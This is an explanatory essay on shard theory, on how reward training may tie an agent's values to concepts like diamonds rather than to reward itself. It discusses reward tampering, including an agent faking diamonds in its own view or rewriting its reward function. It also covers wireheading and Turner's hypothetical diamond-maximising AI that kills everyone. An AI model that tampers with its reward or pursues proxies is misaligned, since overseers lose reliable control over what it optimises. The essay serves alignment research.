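# How Shard Theory Ties an Agent's Values to Concepts in Its World Model

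## Background: reward, world models and shards

Shard theory is an account of how an agent, which may be a person, an animal or an artificial neural network, gets its values by learning from reward. Suppose a designer rewards a robot whenever it comes near a diamond, and after many repetitions the robot reliably seeks out diamonds. Shard theory tries to explain what the robot has come to want.

Quintin Pope, Alex Turner and colleagues (2022) proposed the theory in *Shard Theory*, a series of essays on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Pope and Turner wrote the central essay, on human values. They argue, roughly, that reward gives an agent values mainly about things it has concepts of, such as diamonds, rather than about reward or raw sensation.

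The robot's training history is consistent with at least three goals. The robot may want the reward itself, which is the number its training process computes. It may want a sensory feature that accompanied reward, such as sparkle. Or it may want the diamond, which exists whether or not the robot's camera is pointing at it.

During training, every diamond sparkles and every approach to one brings reward, so we can't tell from the training record whether the robot wants diamonds, sparkle or reward. We could tell from its choice in a room where the three are separate. A real diamond lies in a closed steel box, and a piece of cut glass that sparkles more than any diamond sits on a table. A computer terminal in the corner gives write access to the register that holds the robot's reward. The designer has disconnected the diamond sensor, so neither the box nor the glass will bring any reward. The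 robot knows all of this and has time to go to only one of the three. It will go to the terminal if it wants reward, the table if it wants sparkle, and the box if it wants diamonds.

A robot that walks to the glass because it mistakes the glass for a diamond is wrong about the world, so we can't infer from its walk which of the three it wants.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, describe similar temptations in a small grid of squares. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds about, and its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks. In one version the agent can change the reward function. In another it sees only four squares at a time, and by stepping on a particular square it can add a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture that it tapes to its own camera lens. The reward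 function counts diamonds in that view. So the agent collects the most reward by covering all four squares with fakes and then walking to the goal area. (An agent that wanted reward and an agent that wanted the look of diamonds would both do this, which is why the room above keeps the terminal and the glass apart.)

Everitt and colleagues conclude that a standard reinforcement learning agent may have reason to tamper in this way. But they define such an agent as one that optimises its cumulative reward, so they assume the first of the three answers. Pope and Turner dispute that training with reward produces agents of that kind.

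### Reward, prediction and concepts

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. The usual aim, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is to find the policy with the highest expected cumulative reward, and the learning is "model-free" if the agent learns good actions directly from interaction, without a separate model of the environment. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. Policy gradient methods, a common way to train it, change the network's weights so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. The reward only scales the change in the weights, so the procedure doesn't require the network to represent the reward or the mechanism that computes it.

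Reward also carries little information. A robot that reaches a diamond once an hour gets one informative reward value an hour, while its camera supplies millions of numbers. Self-supervised prediction lets the network learn from the rest of this data. The network predicts something it has not yet seen, such as the next video frame or the next word, and the prediction error is used to correct its weights. In *Shard Theory: An Overview*, Udell (2022) argued that the most intelligent reinforcement learners will all need a loop of this kind, because reward alone is too sparse to make a randomly initialised network capable in a complex environment. He suggested that people might do this by guessing what is at the edge of their vision before turning to look.

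A network that predicts well has learned regularities in what it predicts, and these make up its world model. Researchers use the term loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) applies it to predictive dynamics models, video generators and learned simulators, and adds that a world model needs to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose. In shard theory, an agent's world model includes its predictive machinery and the concepts it has learned about its environment, whether or not these form a separate module.

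*General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a formal argument that capable agents have a world model even if nobody builds one in. It treats an agent as a policy that can take different goals, and assumes that the agent never falls too far short of the best possible performance across a large and varied set of simple goals. One can then use the agent's choices to reconstruct approximately how the environment responds to actions. The original proof assumed that the agent sees the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of the state and to environments that involve chance, and shows that goals made of just two different subgoals are enough for the reconstruction. These results give shard theory only partial support. The proofs show how to recover the probabilities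 that link actions to outcomes, but they do not establish that the network has a compact internal representation of "diamond", which a theory of values about diamonds needs.

The partial view matters because people usually cannot see most of what they care about. A latent variable is something that an agent infers but does not observe directly, such as a diamond behind a wall. Whether something is latent depends on who is observing. Friedl and colleagues (2026), who study how to train AI systems to report their beliefs honestly, use the term for features of the environment hidden from the human interacting with the system.

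Everitt and colleagues describe how a predictive agent can keep track of such things by maintaining a belief state, which summarizes the relevant parts of what it has seen and done so far. The belief state may be a probability distribution over the possible hidden states. If the robot watched someone put the diamond in the box, and nobody has opened the box since, its belief state still assigns a high probability to the diamond being inside, although the camera shows only steel.

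A concept is an internal representation that stands for a kind of thing or situation across many different sensory inputs. Writers on shard theory often call it an "abstraction". The robot's concept of a diamond should be active for a stone in bright light, for the same stone in shadow, and for the closed box when the robot knows there is a diamond inside. A sparkle detector, however, responds to the glass and not to the box.

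### Shards, and an unusual sense of "value"

A shard is a set of learned influences on decisions that grew from similar past reinforcement and are active in some contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, gives the example of friendship. Seeing a friend smile activates the brain's reward centre. Credit assignment, the part of learning that determines which earlier computations a reward strengthens, then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to visit or to tell a joke. This creates a "friendship-shard", which inclines the person to spend time with the friend again when the friend is nearby.

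Udell starts with a baby who gets a lollipop onto its tongue by luck. The sugar sets off inborn reward circuitry, which strengthens whatever computations had just been running, including one that makes the baby reach for a bright red disc in the middle of its visual field. If crying then brings red discs within reach, reward strengthens the computation behind the crying as well, and the two link up. On Udell's account, a typical shard is a chain of many such computations. The baby's first computation responds to a patch of colour, a sensory feature like a diamond's sparkle, and not to the lollipop itself. Shard theory therefore needs to explain how the lollipop, rather than the patch, comes to influence the baby's behaviour.

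Shard theory also implies a limit on what an agent can value. A shard is part of the network, so it can respond only to what the network detects. Udell concludes that no shard can be sensitive to a concept that the network doesn't represent anywhere. Shards may share detectors, in which case they all use a single world model. A shard may instead have its own detectors, and so its own way of dividing the world into concepts, which guides behaviour only once that shard is active. Udell was sympathetic to the programme, but in 2022 he thought it would probably not succeed.

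Pope and Turner use the word "value" for a context-dependent influence of this sort. In their sense, someone values diamonds if, in some range of situations, her concept of a diamond shifts her decisions towards getting or keeping them. In everyday speech, a value is something more considered. The nearest notion in decision theory is a utility function, which ranks all possible outcomes at once. Udell regards shards as the form a utility function takes in a mind too small to hold a complete one. His example is a drinker who alternates between bingeing and carefully avoiding the bar. On his account, some of the drinker's shards keep him away from anything connected with alcohol, but a different shard takes over when he encounters such a thing anyway.

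Reinforcement learning has its own technical use of "value", and it is easy to confuse with this one. Many methods divide the learner in two, as *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) explains. The actor selects actions. The critic estimates a value function V(s), the total reward to expect from state s onwards under the current policy, usually with later rewards counting for less. After each step the learner computes an error,

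r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If the error is positive, things went better than the critic had forecast, and the update makes the actor's last choice more likely.

V(s) is a forecast of reward, whereas a value in shard theory is an influence on action. A robot's critic might assign a high number to the state in which the robot stands at the terminal, while its actor has no tendency to go there. Udell gives heroin as a human parallel, since people know it would massively activate their reward circuitry, yet few take it. The distinction is clearest when the actor alone chooses the action. In methods that take whichever action has the highest estimated return, the forecast itself influences choice, so the two senses partly overlap.

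### AIXI and the dog

In one essay in the series, Turner asks whether a learning agent must care about anything beyond its own inputs, and compares people with AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learner. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives exponentially more weight to simpler ones. It updates on what it observes and chooses the actions that maximise expected cumulative reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no other agent achieves more reward on average across those environments, using the same weights. However, AIXI is not computable, so nobody can build it.

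Turner points out that AIXI terminally values (that is, values for their own sake) only its observations. Its hypotheses may include dogs in any amount of detail, but a dog enters the calculation only as a cause of later observations. People care about dogs themselves, which are latent objects. A dog owner at work still cares whether the dog is all right, even though they can't see it.

AIXI maximises reward, which it receives alongside an observation in a single input called a percept. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out that the original theory therefore covers only agents that maximise an external reward signal. They generalise it to agents with a utility function over the whole interaction history, which is the sequence of actions and percepts. Such an agent need not care about reward, but its utility function still scores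 that history.

This gap may be smaller than it looks, because the history contains everything the agent has to go on. A utility function could in principle score histories by how likely it is, given each history, that a dog is healthy. Everitt and colleagues similarly note that if a reward function can capture a task by reading the agent's beliefs, it can also do so by reading the history. But someone would have to write the utility function and include a definition of dogs, whereas people come to care about dogs without anyone writing that definition. Turner gives an example of how a built-in definition can fail, a variant of AIXI that is given a definition of diamonds and loses its goal once its model of physics changes (an ontological crisis).

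The comparison shows that some learning process produces agents that value latent objects, but it is weaker evidence about neural networks. AIXI's designer specifies its goal in advance, so AIXI is a poor guide to what training would instil. People also differ from artificial networks in many ways, including their inborn reward circuitry.

### Three claims, and what evidence each would need

The statement that a trained network "values diamonds" bundles together three claims:

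1. The network represents the concept of a diamond.
2. That representation drives the agent's choices.
3. The influence survives further learning and changed circumstances.

An agent can have a concept in its world model without valuing what the concept represents. Most people, for example, have a concept of a manhole cover but don't want one. An agent that acts on its concept of a diamond today may also stop doing so after another month of training.

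To show that a network represents diamonds, a researcher has to examine its internal activity, usually with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from that activity whether a diamond is present. If the probe has found the concept of a diamond and not just its appearance, it must detect a diamond inside a closed box, reject glass that looks like a diamond, and give the same answers when the light or angle changes. Even a probe that passes these tests shows only that the network contains the information, not that the network uses it.

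Testing the claim about choice takes more than watching the robot, because a robot that heads for the steel box may only have learned to head for boxes. A researcher could intervene by altering the robot's internal representation so that it places the diamond in a second box, while leaving everything else unchanged. If the robot then heads for the second box, the representation is a cause of its behavior. Erasing the representation is also a useful test, provided that the robot's other skills survive.

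Values in shard theory are contextual, so if the intervention has no effect in a new setting, a defender can reply that the setting lies outside the shard's range. That reply is credible only if the defender specified the range beforehand.

Evidence that a shard's tie to a concept survives takes longer to collect, because the researcher has to repeat the intervention on the same agent after it has trained further or improved its world model. Everitt and colleagues give a small example of what can go wrong in between. One predictive model might encode 90 per cent confidence that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and a later model might encode the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function that takes these numbers as input would then encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the environment has changed. Something similar could happen to a shard if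 the network came to represent diamonds in a different place while the shard's influence on action still started from the old one. Seeing the robot still go to diamonds a year later isn't enough to show that the tie has survived, because another feature, such as sparkle, may have come to drive the behaviour, and only a new intervention would reveal this.

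## The argument that reinforcement ties values to concepts

The case for shard theory begins with an argument Turner made in July 2022 about the human genome. Most people are afraid of death, but Turner argued that evolution probably could not have given them a circuit that produces fear whenever they think about dying. People have to learn the concept of death, and the genome doesn't determine where in the brain the concept will end up or how the brain will encode it.

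### What the genome can reach

Turner illustrates the difficulty with an AI meant to value trees. Suppose its designer plans to give it a utility function that reads the number of trees off the AI's own world model. The AI will probably learn a concept of a tree much like ours. But the designer has to write the utility function before training, when the concept doesn't exist yet, and can't tell which circuits will hold it. This inability to locate a concept before the AI learns it is the problem of information inaccessibility.

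The same problem applies to the genome if the cortex, the brain's outer layer, starts out with mostly random local wiring, as Turner thinks likely. Even the region that handles language varies from person to person. The genome does shape every adult concept indirectly, as a programmer shapes a trained network by choosing the data and the learning algorithm. Turner claims only that it can't specify a circuit that fires exactly when someone is thinking about death. He says the same of thoughts about family, infidelity and social rank.

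Signals from the senses are easier to reach, because they arrive at predictable places. The genome could wire a crude detector for cute faces to the nerve cells that carry signals from the eye, and the detector could trigger reward.

Turner lists three possible conclusions. The genome may have overcome the difficulty of accessing concepts in a way that AI designers could copy, or in a way they can't. Or it may be unable to access most of the concepts people care about, so that values about death or family must come from somewhere else. He argues for the third. If he is right, human values grow out of fairly simple inborn circuitry and a lot of learning.

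Turner uses the case of people born blind to argue that an inborn circuit couldn't find a concept by relying on it being in roughly the same place in every brain. The circuit might work if the concept of a person always formed at a fixed distance from the edge detectors, perhaps because people all learn to detect edges, then shapes, then other people. But the functional areas of the brain develop quite differently in people born blind, so the circuit would target the wrong place, and yet they care about others just as sighted people do.

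Turner first put the chance that the genome reaches several interesting concepts at under 4 per cent, then raised it to 8 per cent after a conversation with Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher. In August 2022 he lowered it to 3 per cent, partly because of a 1950s critique of instinct that traced the pecking of newly hatched chicks to movements that develop inside the egg. In October 2024 he raised it to 30 per cent because of gradient routing, a training method that confines chosen updates to chosen parts of a network, so that a designer can decide in advance roughly where the network will store something. Turner doesn't know whether the brain does anything similar. At 30 per cent, his conclusion is still more likely than not, but it is no longer a near-certainty from which to derive the rest of the theory.

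In a 2023 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment research, Pope suggested another way the genome could link to concepts, which he called "learned pointers". An inborn circuit receives a sensory signal, such as the taste of salt, and learns to predict it from the rest of the brain's activity. Whatever part of the world model predicts salt is then connected to a circuit that the genome specified, and that circuit can make the animal approach or avoid salt. Pope uses this to explain why salt-starved rats seek out a source of salt water that they had previously found only unpleasant.

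A pointer of this kind does let the genome reach a learned concept, through a sensation that accompanies it. The inaccessibility argument therefore rules out less than it first appears to. It is strong against an inborn circuit that has to find a concept by its position, but weak against a circuit that learns to find the concept from what the concept predicts. Death remains a hard case for both kinds of circuit because nobody has experienced it.

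### The objection from heritability

Readers objected that political attitudes are partly heritable, although nobody thinks the brain contains a hard-coded "Democrat", so genes seem to influence even values this abstract. Turner replied by pointing to mathematical ability, which also appears to be heritable. Our ancestors were under little pressure to do mathematics, so he infers that evolution didn't hard-code it. Genes might instead improve the general learning settings in the brain regions that people end up using for mathematics, or change how neurons there initially connect.

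Pope gave a similar answer about values on AXRP. For almost any trait, he starts by guessing that genes and environment each account for about half, but he thinks genes act mostly through the reward circuitry. Someone whose circuits respond strongly to sugar is more likely to grow up liking ice cream, though no gene encodes the concept of ice cream. For religiosity, he suggests people may differ in how rewarding they find awe, which an inborn circuit might detect from broad patterns of electrical activity in the brain.

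A critic with a background in behaviour genetics also objected that genes build spines and retinas without first "scanning" a finished spine, so they shouldn't need to scan a brain to build a value. But a spine forms in the same place in every embryo, while a circuit for the fear of death would have to connect with something that experience puts in place years later.

The replies show that heritable values are compatible with shard theory and that heritability is poor evidence for or against it. A heritability figure measures how much of the variation between people is associated with genetic differences, but not how genes influence values.

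### From the sight of juice to the thought of juice

If inborn circuits mostly respond to sensations, people need some way of getting from rewarded sensations to values about things. Pope and Turner propose one, assuming that most of the cortex learns from scratch, that the brain constantly predicts its own next inputs, and that reward strengthens the thinking that led to it. They illustrate their proposal with a story about a baby and a pouch of apple juice, which they offer as speculation.

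The story begins much like Udell's lollipop example. An inborn circuit produces reward when the baby tastes sugar while hungry, and credit assignment strengthens whatever led her to sip the juice.

After some repetitions, the baby reflexively reaches for a juice pouch when it is in the middle of her visual field. At this stage, only the sight of the pouch triggers the reflex. If she is facing a bare wall, she will behave the same way whether or not there is juice behind her, because the two situations look identical to her.

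Meanwhile her brain has been learning to predict what she will see and feel, and she now has a rough early world model that can represent juice in the room even when she can't see it. At some point she happens to turn round while the model represents juice behind her. She sees the pouch, her old reflex makes her grab it, and she gets sugar. Credit assignment strengthens the grab as before, and it also strengthens turning round when her world model represents juice behind her.

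At this step, a latent variable in the baby's world model begins to guide her behavior, which is no longer tied only to the sensory cue. When she faces a bare wall, she turns around if her world model represents juice behind her and doesn't turn if it represents none there, even though the wall looks the same in both cases.

It is less clear that the latent variable is juice. Her brain may only be predicting that a red pouch would come into view if she turned, and expecting a patch of red would produce the same turn. She would have to get sugar from bottles and cups as well as pouches, in various rooms and lights, before her rewarded acts had something like our concept of juice in common. The story shows how a value can come to depend on the world model, but how broad a concept the value is tied to depends on what else the rewarded occasions shared.

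The baby next learns to plan. By predicting her own sensations, she has already learned what her movements tend to bring about. Reward can then strengthen rules such as "if this movement will probably bring a juice pouch into view, make it". Her impulses also have to fit together, because a hungry baby who keeps turning back and forth between the juice and a friendly adult stays hungry. Pope and Turner describe the outcome as a kind of bidding, in which all the shards use the baby's one world model and each raises the chance of plans that the model predicts will lead to that shard's object. The juice-shard, for example, raises the chance of plans that end in her drinking juice.

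Suppose she grows up and someone offers to put a wire in her brain that stimulates the sugar-reward circuit directly. Her world model correctly predicts that the wire would bring a lot of reward but very little juice. Pope and Turner conclude that the juice-shard would influence her against accepting it. They think this is one reason people mostly don't want to stimulate their own reward circuits.

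They also infer that values in any serious sense form only after a first world model. Most human values seem to concern things in the world, so those values must depend on the state of the world model, which the brain needs time to learn. They therefore think that babies have no recognisable values. Whether that is true depends on what "value" means, since the reflex to grab a pouch already counts as one under their own broad definition. A baby without a world model does lack values about anything she can't currently sense.

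### What a reward strengthens

The juice story works only if credit assignment really does pick out the thought of juice. For policy gradient methods we can check this against the mathematics. Write θ for the network's weights, π(a | s) for the probability that its policy takes action a in state s, τ for one complete run through the environment, and R(τ) for the total reward in that run. The gradient of the expected reward J is

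∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · R(τ) ],

where E is the average over runs that the current policy produces, and the sum is over the time steps in a run. The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in which to change the weights so that the action just taken becomes more likely. The reward R(τ) multiplies that direction. A large reward means a large step, and a negative reward reverses it.

Which weights change depends on how the network produced the action. Imagine a tiny network that only decides whether to turn round. It has two internal features. The feature j is 1 when the network represents juice behind it and 0 otherwise, and the feature q is 1 when it represents its reward circuit as about to fire. The weights w and v connect j and q to the decision, and the probability of turning is

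p = 1 / (1 + e^−(wj + vq)).

When the network turns and receives reward R, the update raises w by αR(1 − p)j and v by αR(1 − p)q, where α is the learning rate.

In this example, both weights start at 0, so p is 0.5, while R is 1 and α is 0.1. If the juice feature is active and the reward feature isn't, then j is 1 and q is 0. The weight from juice rises by 0.05 and the weight from reward doesn't change, so one rewarded turn makes the network more responsive to juice but no more responsive to reward. If both features are active, both weights rise by 0.05. Only the juice weight rises in the first case because only the juice feature was active, and the formula otherwise treats the two features alike.

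Real networks have many layers, and an update also changes the weights that feed into features like j, so training can create new features. Turner revised his account in November 2022 for a related reason. He had written that reward strengthens the computations that preceded it, but he came to think this was too narrow because reward can also build new computations.

Still, he expects a network to learn most easily when it can build on what it has already learned. Someone who already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can quickly learn to run from large furry animals in general. Pope told AXRP about a small experiment that fits this. Researchers trained a network to tell whether points on a plane lay inside a circle of radius 1. After training, a correction at a single point near the edge tended to change the radius of the whole circle rather than make a bump around that point,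 so the network had come to learn in terms of circles. Circles in a plane are very different from juice or diamonds, but the experiment shows one way that what a network has already learned can affect what it learns next.

### Why reward might not become the goal

Turner sums up the consequence as "reward is not the optimization target." He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. A robot would be making this choice if it went to the terminal when it could have gone to the diamond. He argues that training with reward doesn't produce such agents by default.

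Turner's example is an AI that puts rubbish in a bin while a person presses a reward button. The AI is presumably representing rubbish and bins as it works, so reward connects those representations with action. Later it learns that the button exists and what it does, but it has no established tendency to press it because it hasn't so far acted for the sake of the button. Turner adds that an agent which already wants the room clean can foresee that pressing the button would make it an agent that presses buttons and leaves rubbish on the floor. By its present values, that is a bad outcome. He therefore advises keeping the button out of the AI's reach until it can understand this.

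Turner points out that training selects for anything that goes along with reward as strongly as it selects for wanting reward. He is answering a common reply, that training will produce agents that pursue reward because it selects for agents that get a lot of it. If the goal in a maze is the only red object there, agents that go to red objects score as well as agents that want reward. He also notes that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing creatures whose aim is reproductive success. This seems right, but it also means that if selection can't favour a desire for reward over a desire for diamonds, it can't favour the desire for diamonds either. Something in the way learning happens must determine which desire the agent develops.

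Some theorems do guarantee that a learner ends up with a policy that gets the most reward possible. Turner's answer is that they typically need an agent that tries everything. Suppose there is an immensely rewarding drug on the far side of the world. An algorithm that passes the value of each state back to the states before it, over and over, would eventually send the agent across the world to take it. A real agent that never tries the drug gets no such update. (An agent that did try every action would soon destroy itself.)

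Turner accepts several of the argument's limits. If someone bites into a pizza while thinking how rewarding it will be, credit assignment can strengthen that thought about reward. Pope and Turner allow that shards concerned with pleasure can form in this way, and Turner expects generally intelligent agents trained with reward to have some weaker values about reward alongside their main ones. He also thinks that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. That example is awkward for a theory on which people mainly value things in the world. The juice-shard seems to be about juice, but with food, at least, people apparently also value the experience strongly for its own sake.

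The more serious limit is that a language model reads an enormous amount of text before it receives any reward, and some of that text is about reward, grading and machine learning. In 2025 Turner wrote that he hadn't appreciated this when he made the argument. Thoughts about reward can be available from the start of reinforcement learning, and he now thinks that training on human feedback, in which people's ratings supply the reward, may well strengthen them. In terms of the tiny network, q may be 1 from the start, but it would take experiments to find out whether that is true of a given model.

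Critics have also complained that the slogan claims too much. Turner has specified since 2023 that the argument concerns model-free policy gradient methods. One critic replied that it fails even for those methods, because they may train a network that contains its own planning procedure, which may search for reward. This is possible, so the type of training algorithm isn't enough to tell us what the trained agent wants. But it doesn't follow that training usually produces such a search, and the formula gives no reason to expect one unless representations of reward helped produce the rewarded acts.

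The restriction causes a different problem for the juice story. Pope and Turner take no position on which learning algorithm the brain uses, so the formula can't be used to derive what happens in the baby. It shows that one widely used kind of learning behaves as the story requires, and the claim about people depends on the brain being similar in the relevant way.

De Font Reaulx offers a rival account of the same facts, in which reward signals are observations about a hidden quantity, the real value of things to the agent, which the agent then tries to secure. Someone who wants a donut and reads that it has 600 calories wants it less, although she has received no new reward. On this view, she has inferred something about the donut. A shard theorist could reply that the label activates a different shard, one concerned with health, which pushes against the donut. But Pope and Turner themselves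 say that people also change their values through reflection and imitation, and that their account of the juice leaves this out.

### How well the premises hold

The argument would hold even if the cortex had a good deal of inborn structure. Turner notes that learning from scratch is sufficient, but not necessary, to make concepts inaccessible to the genome. An inborn network might still put the concept of death somewhere unpredictable. Pope's version of the premise is moderate. He told AXRP that the genome specifies how the cortical regions start out, though with little behavioural content, and that it directly specifies things such as the heartbeat, the flinch from pain and an infant's tendency to look at faces.

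Part of his evidence is the resemblance between brains and artificial networks. Researchers can predict activity in the brain's language areas from the activity of a language model reading the same text, and they do so better with a trained model than with an untrained one. This suggests that brains and language models learn similar representations, but it is much weaker evidence that they acquire values in the same way.

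Whether an artificial agent's concepts are inaccessible depends largely on timing. The designer of the tree-loving AI can't find the concept of a tree before training, but she can stop halfway, look for it in the partly trained network, and adjust the rest of the training accordingly. A child's genome can't be revised in response to how the child's brain develops. So even if the premise is true of people, it doesn't follow that AI designers must rely on reward alone.

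Pope and Turner also need the agent to have a world model. The theorem in *General agents contain world models* gives exact conditions under which it must have one. The environment has finitely many states and unchanging rules, the agent can get from any state to any other, it always has at least two actions to choose from, and it sees the whole state. It takes goals that consist of up to n sub-goals in order, and n is more than 1. For each such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to some particular next state. Then anyone who knows which action the agent would choose for each goal can estimate P with an error of at most

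√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and see which it pursues, since a competent agent tends to pursue the one it is more likely to achieve. For a transition with probability P = 0.5, the error in the estimate of P is at most 0.1 if the agent does as well as possible on goals with up to 51 sub-goals. If its success rate is only half the best possible, the bound rises to about 0.14. For rare events, an error that is small in absolute terms can be large compared with P, so a capable agent may know little about them.

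A companion theorem covers agents whose goals concern only the next state. These agents can act perfectly without having learned the probabilities, and no one can infer the probabilities from their choices. This fits the baby's progress fairly well, since she can grab a pouch in front of her without a world model but needs one to turn round for a pouch she can't see.

The theorem assumes a minimum success rate on every goal of up to n sub-goals, although the proof needs it only for a small set of n either-or goals. A realistic agent might do very well at some goals and fail completely at others, so Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The theorem's guarantee did not apply to these agents because they failed completely at some goals, but the average error in the recovered model still shrank as they mastered longer goals.

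The theorem leaves two gaps in the argument. It shows that a capable agent's policy contains the information in a world model, but doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan. It also concerns agents that are already capable, whereas the baby in the juice story needs a world model early on, when reward is still forming its habits.

Credit assignment looks like the argument's weakest premise in practice. When developers train a language model with reward, they often give a whole answer one score and apply it to every token. A pointless remark in a good answer is then reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. Over many answers this noise averages out, because pointless remarks also appear in bad answers. Some methods assign credit more accurately by estimating whether the agent would still have received the reward if it had acted differently.

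But these methods assign credit to actions, and shard theory requires credit to go to the right thought. If the baby turns round while representing both the juice and a patch of red, it takes only one action, and crediting that action perfectly still strengthens both representations. Repetition separates them only if one sometimes occurs without the other. A feature that accompanies every reward will never average out, and an accurate expectation of reward, if the agent has one, is by definition such a feature.

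The argument therefore depends mostly on the order of learning. Pope and Turner conjecture that the brain learns abstractions in an order that leads people, fairly reliably, to care about certain objects in the world. A baby understands juice years before she can understand reward circuits, so juice already motivates her by the time she can think about reward.

The tiny network shows why a concept that forms first could have an advantage. Every update contains the factor (1 − p), so learning slows as the rewarded action becomes reliable. Suppose the network has learned to turn for juice with probability 0.99, and only then acquires the feature q, which represents the thought of reward. A rewarded turn now raises the weight from q by only 0.001, compared with 0.05 at the start.

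However, the advantage holds only in familiar situations. In a new task, where the network hasn't yet learned what to do, p is low again and any active feature can gain weight quickly. If an agent meets many new tasks after it has learned about reward, thinking about reward will help it many times. Turner similarly argues that in broad training, the thought of reward could help with every task in the set, while the thought of a sonnet helps only with sonnets. He adds that training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

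The inference from "reward strengthens what was active" to "the agent values things and not reward" therefore depends on which concepts the agent has when it is rewarded. It is persuasive for a child, who has a concept of juice but not of her reward circuitry. It is much less persuasive for a language model that has read about reinforcement learning before being trained with it.

### How much of the theory is new

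A sceptical reader of the series complained that nearly all of its true claims already existed in work on predictive processing, which describes the brain as a prediction machine, and in theories that treat the mind as a collection of agents. In the reader's view, the new claims were mostly confused, including the claim that values are inaccessible to the genome and some naive ideas about reinforcement learning. The reader also objected that new terms such as "shard" hide the connection with existing research.

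Other readers found precedents too. In the brain of the lamprey, a jawless fish, separate regions send competing signals for feeding, fleeing or mating, and another structure lets the strongest through. Since the 1990s, reinforcement learning has had "options", which are sub-policies that a higher-level controller switches on and off. Behavioural economists have long argued that people construct their preferences when they have to choose, and that these preferences depend on the context.

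One answer is that independent precedents are encouraging. The reader who brought up the lamprey took it as a sign that the outline of shard theory was probably correct. When shard theory was compared with economics, Turner replied that the two address different questions. The economists describe preferences that vary with context, while shard theory is a hypothesis about where such preferences come from. Turner also contrasted shard theory with the view that much of what humans value comes from inherited machinery that certain situations switch on, whereas he and Pope think values are mostly learned.

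These answers deal with the charge of unoriginality better than with the charge of confusion. The idea that the brain predicts its inputs and learns from reward is old, but Pope and Turner add an account of how the two kinds of learning combine so that a reward for a taste produces a value about a thing. The precedents don't obviously contain that account. Turner considers their argument about the genome weaker than he did in 2022, and their argument about reward needs the qualification about which concepts come first.

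It is also unclear what would refute the theory. When asked for a falsifiable prediction, Turner replied that the best way to attack the theory is through its assumptions, for instance by showing that the brain doesn't do reinforcement learning. He thinks different histories of reward can produce a very wide range of values, so few particular values would count against it. As an example of what the theory excludes, the main essay points out that people don't become timid near tall sunflowers, which the theory predicts because people have no history of being rewarded for timidity near them. But most theories of human values would predict this too. A better test would be to predict, before training, which of several concepts a particular agent will come to value.

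## The diamond thought experiment and the dispute over which concept is learned

Diamonds were a test case in AI safety well before shard theory. In 2015, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the AI safety organisation Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, wrote an encyclopedia-style article for Arbital called *Diamond maximizer*. It describes the problem of writing a computer program that would create as much diamond as is physically possible. The program can run on an absurdly large computer, so speed is not a concern.

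Yudkowsky chose diamond because it is easy to define. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and the program's utility adds up how long each such atom stays bonded this way. There is little disagreement about what to count, as there would be with a goal such as human happiness, so any difficulty that remains can't come from the complexity of human values.

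The computer is a physical object, so the program has to reason about itself and about any machines it builds. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* simplifies the task by putting the processor outside the world it acts on and leaving out other agents of the same kind. Even then, the designer must connect the definition of diamond to the program's model of the world without knowing in advance what that model will look like, which is the same problem the designer of the tree-loving AI faced.

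### Turner's training plan

Turner (2022), in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, proposed skipping the definition and training an agent around actual diamonds. He also changed the goal from making as many diamonds as possible to making a great many, and allowed the agent to care about other things too. In a note added that December, he called getting an agent to settle on optimising a single quantity like diamonds extremely hard and "anti-natural".

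In Turner's story, the AI eventually kills everyone and then makes its diamonds. He allows this because he only wants to know whether training can make an AI care about diamonds rather than a proxy, meaning a feature that accompanied diamonds in training but may not accompany them later. He made up many of the details and doesn't present the story as a forecast. Even in 2022, he thought language modelling was a more likely route to very capable AI than the robot he describes.

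Training starts with self-supervised prediction on a large dataset of images, text and other data in which diamonds appear more often than usual. Turner expects the network to form a concept of a diamond much like ours if the natural abstraction hypothesis is right. The hypothesis is that many different learners converge on much the same concepts because the world's structure favours them. One reader replied that Turner greatly overestimated how natural the diamond concept is.

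The network then learns to move by imitating people, first in simulation and later as a real robot. Some of the people in the demonstrations walk to diamonds because they want them. A concept of diamonds helps the network predict where these people will go, so imitation training also pushes the network to represent diamonds.

The trainer introduces reward only at this stage, using a policy gradient method and rewarding the robot for going near a diamond it can see. The network can already recognise a diamond and walk, so it needs only a small change in its weights to walk towards a diamond when there is one. Turner expects the updates to make mostly changes of this kind.

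However, an equally small change might make the robot walk towards gems, shiny things or any object. Turner therefore adds contrast cases, in which the trainer replaces the diamond with a sapphire, five chairs, a white shiny object or some other small object, and penalises the robot for approaching. Turner imagines between 50 and 1,000 trials. If researchers can read the network's internal features, they can also choose the cases so that only the diamond feature separates the rewarded approaches from the penalised ones.

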